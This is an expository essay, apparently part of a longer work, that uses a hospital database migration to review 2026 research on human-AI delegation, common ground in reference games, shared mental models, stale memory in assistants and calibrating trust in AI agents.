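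At the hospital, the reply works well for part of the job. Staff can require every future appointment in the old database to appear in the new one, and a program can check that by morning. Duplicate patients are harder to check. Merging them is supposed to reduce the number of patients, so staff cannot tell from the total whether the agent has merged a father and son. The analyst would have to look at individual cases. If the agent made 2,000 merges and 10 were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of the errors. The analyst would do much better if the agent marked the merges it was least sure of, which is the kind of observability that Coactive Design requires, supplied at the end instead of during the work.

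Goals are harder to separate from the work than the reply suggests, because people often find out what they want by seeing a draft. Supporters of delegation can answer this objection in a way that Licklider's contemporaries could not. When a complete attempt takes little time and effort, the hospital can look at the finished test database, correct its instructions and have the agent start again, instead of working out what it wants through conversation. This stops working once the clinics are using the new system, since some mistakes will already have reached patients.

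### Needing a person's skill or a person's authority

If the agent could do the entire migration as well as the engineer and analyst together, they would depend on it, but it would no longer need their help. On Victor and Blackburn's index, if the agent's own actions score 4 and the engineer's actions have no effect on its results (F = 0), the agent's dependence on the engineer is 0. If the engineer can reject the finished database, F rises to 4 and the index to 0.5. The analyst who could not start without the agent's export also scored 0.5, so the index does not distinguish between needing someone's permission and needing their work.

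An agent may need a person's skill or an institution's authority. It needs the analyst's skill when it cannot tell a duplicate record from a relative's, and better software can end that need. It needs the hospital's authority to delete the old database because the hospital is accountable to its patients for those records. A more accurate agent would still need that authority, unless the hospital or the law gave it away.

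A mathematics paper from August 2026 shows that skill and responsibility can be separated. Its author is Claude (2026), and its first page attributes the argument and the verification to the model. Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, though Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the human help as little more than encouragement. Two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, "take responsibility for its communication". They also contributed some skill by working out how the result related to earlier research, and Anthropic reports that Claude had recommended a check by a human number theorist. A model could learn to place a result in context, but the customs of mathematics would have to change before it could take responsibility for one.

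An arrangement that needs people only for their authority is more accurately called "supervised delegation" than symbiosis in Licklider's sense. The institution can stop requiring a person's signature, whereas the fig tree cannot do without its insect. Supervised delegation may be the better arrangement for work that people can specify and test. Where goals are still forming, or only someone with local knowledge can recognise a mistake, the agent still needs human skill, so there is still a case for partnership.

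Authority also takes some skill to use. An engineer who no longer understands the migration can still refuse to approve it, but has no good way of knowing when they should.

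## Can people and AI systems reach common ground?

Nobody at the hospital can use their skill or authority well unless the engineer, the analyst and the agent mean the same thing by phrases like "old appointments". This shared understanding matters as much in delegation as in partnership, because an agent working alone overnight will act on its own interpretation of the instruction. Long before language models existed, psychologists explained how people reach this kind of understanding with each other. In 2026, several research groups tested whether people can reach it with an AI system.

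### How people ground a conversation

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the standard theory of how people reach common ground in 1991. What a speaker says becomes common ground only once the listener shows that they have understood it, perhaps with an "uh-huh", a relevant reply or continued attention. If the listener has misunderstood, one of them has to notice and make a correction, which researchers call a repair.

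As Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley explain in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people move on once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. For example, the analyst might just nod on hearing that there are "about forty" duplicates, but would read a patient's number back digit by digit before deleting the record.

People also try to reduce the total effort of a conversation, not just their own. Offering a rough description and letting the listener ask about it is often quicker than taking a minute to compose a perfect one. Speakers also break long messages into instalments and check after each one that the listener is following.

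The effort these steps take depends on the medium. Saying "uh-huh" on the phone takes almost none, while doing the same in a text chat requires a separate message. However, both people in a chat can scroll back and reread what they agreed on.

Grounding can also fail without anyone noticing, because people readily take silence for agreement. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes studies in which two people discussed a route using slightly different maps. If one map showed a landmark once and the other showed it twice, the pair could agree on "the" landmark while looking at different places.

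### Conceptual pacts

Psychologists often study grounding with the repeated reference game. Two players see the same tangrams (abstract silhouettes made from simple shapes) in different orders. One player, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. They play several rounds with the same figures.

In the first round a director might say, "It looks like someone ice skating, with one leg stretched out behind." By the last round, "the skater" is enough. *From partners to populations* (2021) calls this shortening the best-known result of the game.

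This is a conceptual pact, the kind of agreement that the Galois researchers wanted to use in their synthetic commander. In Brennan and Clark's 1996 account, a pact is a temporary way of seeing and naming something that holds only between particular partners. A matcher who has not played the earlier rounds may respond more slowly to "the skater" or not understand it. Partners also tend to keep a name even when a more efficient one is available.

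Researchers therefore look for rising accuracy over the rounds, which shows that the players understand each other better, and for shorter, repeated names, which show that they are relying on what they have already agreed on.

### Common ground as a set of possible worlds

*A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) turned this into a formal model. The program that plays the matcher is another machine co-performer. Galois funded the work.

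In the model, a possible world is one complete way of attaching names to figures. The common ground, C, is the set of worlds that the conversation has not yet ruled out. Each utterance, φ, is an instruction to update that set by keeping only the worlds that fit it:

C after φ = C ∩ (worlds that fit φ)

The program keeps track of the pacts in three lists. The settled list holds pacts that must be true, the possible list holds pacts that might be true, and the rejected list holds pacts that must be false.

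Suppose there are three figures, A, B and C, and the director has a different name for each: "the skater", "the monk" and "the reader". There are six ways to match the names to the figures, so the game starts with six possible worlds.

| Director's words | Figures that fit | Settled | Possible | Rejected | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | | 6 |
| "The skater" | A, B | | skater = A, skater = B | | 4 |
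| "One leg out behind" (same figure) | B, C | skater = B | | skater = A, skater = C | 2 |
| "The monk" | A | skater = B, monk = A | | skater = A, skater = C, monk = B, monk = C | 1 |

Neither description of the skater is enough alone, but only B fits both. After "the monk", only one world remains, and in it "the reader" is figure C. A person would work this out by elimination, but the program adds the pact to the settled list only once a description fits C alone. If a description fits no figure, the program rejects every pairing for that name and stops using the name.

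The lists are easy to inspect. A hospital could keep similar lists for its migration, with "old appointments = more than two years old" under "settled" and two candidate meanings of "duplicate" under "possible". Anyone who disagreed could point to the entry.

However, the model leaves out two important parts of grounding. The program cannot remove a pact from the settled list, so if it wrongly matches "the skater" to figure A, it can never repair the mistake. It also settles a pact without telling the director. For Clark and Brennan, something becomes common ground only when both people have evidence that the other accepts it. Bingham's lists record one listener's conclusions, which the speaker may not share.

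### A matcher that could not ask questions

Bingham tested the program on a public collection of games between people, which Hawkins, Frank and Goodman released with *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019). The program reduced each of the director's messages to its main words, added "tangram figure" and searched the web for images. It then compared the images with each of 12 tangrams.

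The program identified the right figure from a single description 41.66 per cent of the time, compared with 8.33 per cent expected by chance. The right figure was among its top five guesses 83.56 per cent of the time.

In the results, the program needed about 35 per cent fewer utterances per figure than people did (1.78 compared with 2.73). This does not match the abstract, which reports 65 per cent fewer, though 1.78 is about 65 per cent of 2.73.

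Even the smaller saving is doubtful, because it may include quick mistakes, which should not count as an advantage. Bingham lists seven of the 12 figures as needing exactly one utterance. If all the figures came up equally often, the program would have settled on an answer for at least 58 per cent of them after one description, yet it identified only 41.66 per cent correctly.

The comparison with people was also wrong. The paper reported human accuracy from one description as 20 per cent, but said below the same figures that people had identified none. In August, Bingham published a correction, *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), which explains that 20 per cent was the human error rate. People were right about 77 to 80 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the program.

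The correction also withdraws the claims that the program outperformed people and was the first of its kind. The web searches had sometimes returned the tangrams themselves, although the February paper reported a manual check for this. About 18 per cent of the sampled images were near-copies of the target. When Bingham filtered out close matches, accuracy from one description fell to 29.2 per cent.

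A more basic problem is that the games were recordings. A human matcher who could not decide between two figures might ask, "Pointy feet?" The program could only wait for the director's next message, which might have been the answer to a question a human matcher had asked. It sometimes benefited from grounding by other people, and no director ever had to deal with its mistakes. Bingham now presents the three lists as one component of a future system and calls a live test with people the most important next step.

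### Live games with people

Language models had a poor record at grounding before these tests. In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that models produced far fewer grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, than people did, and tended to assume common ground instead of building it. The following year Shaikh and colleagues examined logs of real chatbot conversations and found that early failures to ground predicted trouble later.

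In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.2 play a live reference game over text chat, using pictures of baskets, which lack obvious names. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among a larger set and arrange them. Each pair played four rounds without swapping roles. The study included 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of AI systems and 39 mixed pairs.

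The pairs of people improved from 80 per cent accuracy to over 90 per cent and used fewer words each round. One pair came to call one basket "scary rodent". Another could refer to "the one we worked hard on last time".

When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy began at 85 per cent and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes added details to a description that had already worked, or described the wrong basket. Matchers who initially asked questions often gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy began lower than in any other pairing and did not improve, even though these pairs exchanged the most words.

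The researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick, which may have hurt its performance. In the main experiment, the performance of pairs of AI systems fell from 92 to 77 per cent over the four rounds, but in follow-up runs with reasoning turned on, pairs finished between 92 and 100 per cent. The researchers ran each follow-up setting only once or twice, though, and no people took part.

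In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern with tangrams. Players swapped roles after every turn and described each of ten figures five times. The AI player was GPT-5, and the 109 human participants were not told whether their partner was a person.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
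|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |

The mixed pairs built some common ground, since they became more accurate, but they finished less accurate than pairs of people were at the start. GPT-5 could learn from earlier rounds, since two copies of it paired together became almost perfectly accurate, but it never learned to be brief.

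People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Pairs of people used an analogy, such as "the ice skater", in 68 per cent of their descriptions. Pairs of AI systems did so in 5 per cent, and the rest of their descriptions were wholly or partly geometric. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages with people became as short as those between people, and accuracy rose a little but remained well below that of human pairs.

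Jones and colleagues think partners need a similar way of seeing things before they can form pacts. Partners who both see a skater only have to agree on the word, but if one sees a skater and the other sees two triangles above a square, a shorter message makes the problem worse.

The two studies disagreed about whether AI systems can form pacts with each other. An older test suggested that they cannot. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell found in 2025 that pairs of people improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of a tangram game, while pairs of AI systems, using five different models, formed no comparable conventions.

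Members of both 2026 teams worked together on *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), which traces much of the disagreement to the instructions given to the models. They had pairs of AI systems play 40 games with the baskets. GPT-5.5 used an average of 710 words a round when told to be informative but concise. Explicit instructions to shorten and reuse its descriptions cut that by 76 per cent. By the fifth round under those instructions, it described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, and its partner placed 97.5 per cent correctly.

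So a model can use short, stable names when told to, without inferring from the conversation that they would help. People shorten a name because they have evidence that their partner understands it. A model that shortens names on a schedule may do so before its partner understands them, and these games could not reveal that problem because both players were copies of the same model.

### Mistakes that nobody repairs

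Reference games end with a score, so players find out when they have misunderstood each other, but at work people often have to notice misunderstandings themselves. Poelitz and colleagues studied this difference with a puzzle in which a Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and a Worker has to rebuild it from 24 similar pieces that the Helper cannot see. Forty people each played one role while GPT-4.1 played the other. In half the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress.

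Pairs who shared this view completed more puzzles correctly. Neither group became more accurate over four puzzles, even though the same pieces reappeared.

People who can no longer see each other's work normally talk more to make up for it, but these human-AI pairs asked fewer questions and corrected fewer misunderstandings. When one participant asked GPT-4.1, "is that right?", the model replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to correct the same piece again in the next puzzle.

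Some participants formed a lopsided pact with GPT-4.1. It used code numbers for the pieces, and people began to use them too, writing "ID16" instead of describing a spiral. This made their instructions clearer, but the people had to adapt to the model and remember or look up the numbers.

In a follow-up, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the same researchers gave newer models recorded instructions from the puzzle. GPT-4.1 responded with a request for clarification in 3.5 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 16.7 per cent, with GPT-5.5 in between. When the researchers separately prompted the models to express doubt, they reported more of it for vague instructions. But when similar pieces made a clear-sounding instruction ambiguous, errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent and reported doubt hardly changed.

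The hospital's duplicate records pose the same kind of problem. The request "Merge the two records for John Smith" sounds precise, and it is difficult only because the database also contains his son. A model that responds to vague wording but overlooks similar candidates would ask what "the old stuff" means but merge the Smiths' records without asking.

People did not make up for what the models left out of their messages. The researchers showed 210 participants recorded turns from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each placement. Those who saw only the model's ordinary message accepted 78 per cent of the wrong placements and could not tell right ones from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the mistakes, participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong placements and still accepted 74 per cent of the correct ones.

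That improvement is close to the best possible, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and added the doubt to those. When they instead added doubt based on the model's uncertainty, participants deferred to the warnings without making better decisions. The participants were also judging recordings, and people might check more carefully when their own work is at stake.

### Does the appearance of partnership cause the failure?

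*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* offers an explanation for failures like these. Based on 16 interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners, it distinguishes three ways of working with a language model:

- **One-shot assistance:** the person makes a request and corrects the output afterwards.
- **Weak collaboration:** the two exchange many messages, but the person finds and repairs nearly all the misunderstandings.
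- **Grounded collaboration:** the system also states its assumptions, keeps track of the context and helps with repairs.

The paper proposes that collaboration breaks down when it looks like a partnership but the two sides haven't established enough common ground to support one. Weak collaboration is the typical example, because a long exchange of messages can look like teamwork even if one side is correcting all the misunderstandings.

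The puzzle study fits this explanation, since people accepted fluent confirmations of wrong placements. Other results suggest that poor grounding alone can cause failure, without any illusion of partnership. Participants in the basket game rated their AI partners at about 13 out of 100 for human-likeness, and accuracy was still poor. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson et al., 2025), models worked with each other, so there was no human partner to mislead, yet some small models that solved mazes well alone failed almost completely in certain pairings.

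The second tangram experiment even suggests the opposite. When GPT-5 had instructions to write like a person, 59 per cent of its partners believed it was one, compared with 12 per cent for the ordinary version. Pairs with the humanlike version were slightly more accurate. But the instructions also improved GPT-5's descriptions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of seeming human.

A more cautious claim, that poor grounding causes the mistakes and a convincing appearance of partnership may stop people from catching them, is easier to defend. Researchers could test it by keeping a model's descriptions and questions the same, changing only how strongly it presents itself as a partner, and counting the mistakes people miss. The interviews cannot show whether the claim is true, because the paper has no measure of grounding that is independent of how well the collaboration went.

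Its most practical suggestion is to track who repairs misunderstandings. The hospital could count the misunderstandings in its migration and note whether the agent or a person caught each one. If the engineer caught 19 out of 20, the agent would be doing little to establish common ground, even if its messages were friendly.

### What training can fix and what the interface withholds

Some of these failures come from how developers train models. Writing a long message takes a person time and effort, but a model has no such reason to be brief. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained a model in simulated games that took account of both success and message cost (*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, 2025). Jones and colleagues report that it then formed conventions with human listeners, although the model always did the describing. Hua, Wang and Artzi instead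 trained models on examples of people forming conventions (*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, 2025). Their models' messages became up to 26 per cent shorter in a reference game, but the models still fell short of people.

Training may also teach models to ask more questions and to notice when two candidates fit the same description. Getting them to see an unfamiliar object as people do may be harder, and short analogies alone did not achieve this.

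Other failures come from information missing from the interface. Pairs did better when the Helper could see the work, even though both versions of the puzzle used GPT-4.1. Training can't give a model access to a board that the software doesn't send it.

In the basket games, some of what looked like an inability to use common ground may have been due to missing information. In the January experiment, the software showed GPT-5.2 each round's pictures once and did not include them in later rounds. The researchers reasoned that people could not look back at the pictures either, but people could remember the baskets, while the model kept only the text of the earlier conversation. In the later games between AI systems, the software included the pictures from every past round, and accuracy stayed high. The researchers had also made other changes, including fixing errors in their code, so the pictures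 may explain only part of the improvement.

The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.5. A stronger model may do better where results depend on the model, but both it and its partners would still need access to the shared work.

At the hospital, the analyst's screen could number the sample pairs, and the agent could see the same numbers. The analyst could then write "not 14" instead of describing the father and son. The agent should also report which records it chose, with their dates of birth, before it merges them. If it only repeated the instruction, as the AI Workers in the puzzle often did, and said "I'll merge the two records for John Smith," the analyst would have no evidence that it had found the right ones.

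A list of agreed terms like Bingham's would also help, as long as people could move an entry out of the settled column. Keeping the list accurate over a long project is a separate problem. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether an agreement survives when a system compresses a conversation into memory.

Even if the agent asked more questions, people would still need to check its work. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that answering a clarifying question makes people feel understood, so they check the agent's next answer less carefully even if it still contains errors. So an analyst who has just explained what counts as a duplicate should still look at the sample pairs.

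## Does shared understanding last through long projects?

On the fourth day of the hospital's project, the engineer and the agent agreed to leave appointments older than two years out of the test copy. By the second week, that agreement could be wrong even if everyone remembers it. Memory alone no longer separates a teammate from an assistant. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that update what their assistants remember about a user. An assistant with a memory can repeat the two-year rule, but a teammate also has to notice when the rule no longer suits the work, know who is relying on it, and raise it with them.

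### Shared mental models

Psychologists who study teams say that members work well together when they have a shared mental model, meaning compatible expectations about the task and about who knows and does what. Janis Cannon-Bowers and colleagues brought together the early research on this in 1993. The part about who knows what is also called transactive memory. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give the examples of aircrews who can anticipate a handover without discussing it because they have a shared mental model, and programmers who know which colleague to ask about each part of a system because they have a good transactive memory.

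The members do not all need the same knowledge. The hospital's analyst does not need to know how the engineer sets up a server, but must know that the engineer will start the final load on Thursday night and cannot add a report after that.

Storing a record does not by itself give a team a shared mental model. The project's files might contain the rule "Leave out appointments older than two years." A newcomer who read it could not tell whether the rule is still in force, whether the analyst ever accepted it, or whether the two years are counted back from today or from the night of the switch. The people who agreed on the rule can answer those questions for as long as they remember.

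### Coordination continuity

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper from that November, studies what happens to such records over months. Two of the researchers, Siân Lindley and Christian Poelitz, had also worked on the puzzle experiments about common ground. The paper uses "coordination continuity" to mean how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for interdependent action as the work goes on.

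In one account, shared understanding goes through a cycle of four stages. People and agents build enough understanding to start, act on it, drift apart in their interpretations as the work changes, and then rebuild it. Drift does no harm as long as everyone's next actions still fit together. For example, a statistician and a biologist can disagree about why a result matters and still agree on the next test.

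The researchers developed the idea from three settings. One was a small scientific team that worked with large biological datasets and kept its notes, specifications and earlier work in a shared repository. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time, and three people gave different answers to one of them. The team settled a lot in these sessions, but much of the discussion never reached the repository. When someone passed on agent-written code, the next person could often see what it did but not why the team had wanted it that way.

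The second setting was a machine-learning research team that planned its work in two-week periods. Members believed they shared an objective but understood its priorities or its measure of success differently, and they often found out only at the next meeting. Agents widened these differences by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

The researchers also studied their own working environment, a repository of goals, specifications, agent instructions and 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the written goals first. The team often changed its mind in meetings without updating those goals, so an agent could work from an outdated goal even though a transcript recorded the newer thinking.

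Lindley and colleagues draw eight design implications from this, and three of them would make the most difference at the hospital:

- **Show the status of a record:** people and agents should be able to see whether a decision is current, what has replaced it, and who disagrees with it.
- **Keep the reasons:** a team should record why it made a decision if nobody could judge the decision later without knowing that. Recording every exchange would take too much effort.
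- **Prompt a check at consequential moments:** these are points where someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status, and a mistake would be costly to undo or would spread to others. Handovers are a clear case.

They also warn against software that quietly settles disagreements on people's behalf, and against telling everyone everything.

The framework is untested, as Lindley and colleagues acknowledge. They studied four people in the first team and seven in the second, used AI to help analyse the interviews, and built the third environment themselves. The three breakdowns are believable, and the machine-learning team's breakdown looks as if it could happen without any AI. But nobody has shown that teams using the framework have fewer breakdowns. A fair test would give similar teams the same project, change a few requirements halfway through, and count how many outdated decisions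 each team acted on.

### What context files add

Programmers already write records for agents in context files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files contain an overview of a program and instructions for working on it, such as how to run the tests. More than 60,000 public projects include one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these context files help. Four coding agents tried 300 tasks from popular projects that had no context files and 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects that did. They tried every task without a file and with an AI-generated one, and also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

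| Context file | Projects | Change in success rate | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Popular | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-generated | Less-known | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written | Less-known | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-generated ones. The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a packaging tool, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the program, which raised the cost. The overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

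Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude solved 53 per cent of its tasks without a context file and 56 per cent with one. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents lacked programming skill rather than information about the project. However, the study used only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that a study of that size would miss even a 30-point difference about four times in ten.

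One file did change how Claude worked. It contained a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and Claude then ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

Neither study followed a long project. Every task started afresh, and Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI agent write a precise specification for each of the 138 tasks. An agent with a complete specification has little use for a record of earlier decisions. The hospital's agent does need such a record, because it could not work out the two-year rule from the old tables. The results are a good reason to avoid long general summaries, but they are much weaker evidence against what Gloaguen and colleagues recommend, a short note of something the agent cannot find elsewhere.

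### When the memory is out of date

Many memory systems save statements as they arrive and later retrieve those most similar to the question. If a fact has changed, the old and new versions look equally relevant. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rode for. A standard similarity search put an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time.

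Moving the most recent match to the top raised the share of correct first results from 46 to about 93 per cent. But the old version usually stayed among the top five, and one of the two AI models that answered from these results did worse than before. Overwriting the old version avoids that problem if the system can tell when two statements concern the same fact. A method that looked for full names put the current version first 97 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent of the time when later statements used short forms of the names. People on a project often use short forms, and the hospital's staff might call their rule "the two-year rule" one day and "the cut-off" the next.

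A change is harder to catch when nobody mentions the old fact. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work, and months later says they have broken a leg. An assistant planning the user's commute should no longer suggest cycling, although the user never withdrew the first statement. The researchers wrote 400 cases of this general kind, and the best model they tested answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often found the newer statement but failed to act on it, and they tended to accept outdated assumptions in the questions.

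### Capable models that work badly together

Even an up-to-date record is not enough if two partners read it differently. Davidson and colleagues studied this problem in *The Collaboration Gap* (COLM 2026), using six-by-six mazes. Two AI agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, and nobody told them how to refer to the squares. For comparison, a single model received both maps and solved the maze alone.

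The score is the share of the shortest route that the pair covered:

Score = (length of shortest route − distance left) / length of shortest route

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route through a maze scores 0.75. Nearly all of the 32 models did reliably worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for example, could solve the mazes by itself, but two copies of it finished only 1 per cent of them.

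| Opening agent | Partner | Average score | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Some failures began with a mismatch that neither agent noticed. In a game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The two agents then agreed that an open square was a wall.

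A good first message closed much of the gap. In one game, o3, a stronger OpenAI model, opened by listing every square it could see, stating where its numbering began, and asking for the squares it was missing. Weaker models scored substantially higher when o3 wrote just their first message. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the vaguer style its partner had set.

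These results apply only partly to teams with people. Every player was an AI model instructed to hurry. A person might have spotted the swapped coordinates, or trusted a confident partner and missed them too. Games also lasted at most 50 turns, so they cannot show whether an agreement would hold for weeks. Two copies of GPT-5 lost almost nothing by working together, so the gap is not a fixed limit. The most useful lesson for the hospital is to settle its notation before the first export. If the old database writes 3 April as 03/04 and the agent reads that as 4 March, no error will appear because both dates are valid.

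Telling agents to maintain a shared mental model does not reliably help. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave newer models instructions based on shared mental model theory. In a shape-trading game, the instructions raised average earnings among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 285 to 305, but lowered them from 335 to 258 when the agents could not see one another's progress.

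### One outdated decision at the hospital

The analyst's reports and the lack of space on the test server were the reasons for the two-year rule. The new live system was never short of space, so only the reports justify applying the rule to the final load.

Suppose the clinics ask the analyst on the eighth day for a report comparing missed visits over three years. The analyst asks the agent to prepare it, and nobody mentions the rule. Like the broken leg, the request changes what the agent should do without contradicting anything on record. An assistant with a memory might build the report, then retrieve the rule the next day and apply it to the final load. The report would show no missed visits in the earliest year, and a clinic manager could wrongly conclude that patients had kept all their appointments that year.

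An AI teammate would connect the rule to the analyst's reports, because the record of the rule lists those reports as a reason for it. The teammate could continue some of its work while it waited for an answer.

| Next step | What the agent should do | Who should hear, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Load the last two years | Act | Nobody, because the new report does not change this step |
| Load or leave out the third year | Ask before the final load | The analyst, who knows what the report needs, and the engineer, who has to allow time for a longer load |
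| Replace a draft report already sent out | Notify | The managers who received it, because they may be using its figures |
| Delete the old database | Stop and ask | The person responsible for the hospital's records, because nobody could recover the missing year afterwards |

A change needs to reach those who must decide, those whose next step depends on it, and those who have already relied on the old version. Everyone else can find it in the project log.

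A rough test for whether to ask is:

chance that the decision is out of date × cost of acting on it > cost of asking

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 10 per cent and repeating the load would take ten hours. The expected delay is one hour, so a five-minute question is worthwhile. If the agent is equally unsure about the label on a disused table, which would take ten minutes to correct, the expected delay is one minute, so it should choose a label, log the choice and carry on.

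The agent's estimate of the chance is the weak point in this calculation. In the puzzle experiments, models reported barely more doubt when an instruction sounded clear but was ambiguous. This is another reason to agree in advance which steps the agent may never take alone, however confident it is.

### Retrieval, decision records and scheduled checks

Retrieval is the remedy that initially takes the least of people's time, because nobody has to write anything specially for it. It works well for finding out what someone said, but it is a poor way to learn whether a decision still stands, and a bigger archive can make that harder. People may later have to check what the agent found or repair what it did with an old version.

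A decision record states what the team decided and why, what the decision covers, who agreed to it, who relies on it and whether it is still in force. *PACMI* (2026) similarly argues that memory systems should track which memories depend on which others and keep the outdated ones. The hospital, for instance, would need the old rule to explain why the totals in the test copy differ from the final ones. PACMI's method starts with links from the benchmark's annotations, so it does not show that software can identify those links during a real project.

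Someone has to write these records and keep them up to date. Writing a dozen at ten minutes each would take two hours, before any revisions. The records can also contain errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a guide to a library of agent skills that contained three inconsistent counts. It recommends maintaining context files as carefully as a system's settings, and describes a context file that a program can check against its source.

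Scheduled checks can catch drift that nobody has noticed, as the machine-learning team's meetings did, but people can work from different assumptions until the next check. An after-action review would find the missing year only after the data had been loaded. Daily ten-minute checks would take the engineer and the analyst a combined 200 minutes over ten working days, while checks before only the four riskiest steps would take 80. The agent can do some checks alone, such as looking for any report that covers a longer period than the data it is about to load.

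The hospital would probably do best with a few decision records for rules that other people's work depends on, retrieval for everything else, and a check before any step that is hard to undo. This is a judgement based on separate studies, none of which compared the three remedies on the same long project.

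## Can trust be calibrated over a working relationship?

Checking the hospital's agent takes time, so the engineer and the analyst will probably check it less as they come to trust it. This saves work if the agent deserves their trust, but otherwise lets mistakes through.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean an attitude, an act or a property of a machine. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes the three. Trust is the attitude, an expectation that a person or machine will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you could be let down. Reliance is the act of depending on the system, such as accepting its merge of two patient records without opening either. Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do.

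Trust and reliance often differ. An analyst who distrusts the agent may still accept its merges because they have no time to check them, and one who trusts it may do a small job by hand because setting up the agent takes longer. People who are confident in their own ability also tend to keep control. The hospital therefore can't measure staff trust in the agent just by counting accepted merges.

People can trust automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

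Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other aspects of how well trust matches a system. Resolution is whether trust changes by a similar amount when capability changes. Specificity is whether a person's trust distinguishes between the system's functions, and between different moments or situations. An analyst who trusts the agent "quite a lot" with everything may be well calibrated on average but have no specificity.

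### Why average trust is not enough

In a hypothetical example, the agent proposes what to do with 1,000 pairs of records that might be duplicates. Of these, 700 are routine and 300 are exceptions, such as relatives who share a name and an address. The agent is right on 80 per cent of the routine pairs and 50 per cent of the exceptions. The analyst, working alone, is right on 65 per cent of each.

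| What the analyst does | Routine pairs right | Exceptions right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the agent | 560 | 150 | 710 (71%) |
| Never relies on it | 455 | 195 | 650 (65%) |
| Relies on it only for routine pairs | 560 | 195 | 755 (75.5%) |

An analyst who knows only the agent's average accuracy, 71 per cent, can do no better than accept everything, which gives 710 correct decisions out of 1,000. The other 45 correct decisions come from knowing where the agent is weak.

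The analyst also has to recognise an exception when it appears. If they sort a share *s* of each kind of pair correctly, the share of correct decisions is:

Correct decisions = 60.5% + 15% × s

If the analyst sorts every pair correctly, the result is 75.5 per cent, but if only 70 per cent are sorted correctly, it falls to 71 per cent, no better than accepting everything. Sorting accurately enough to do better is hard, because a father and son at the same address look very like a routine duplicate.

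The right policy can also change even if the agent stays the same. If exceptions rose to 60 per cent of the pairs, the agent's overall accuracy would fall to 62 per cent, and an analyst who still accepted everything would do worse than working alone.

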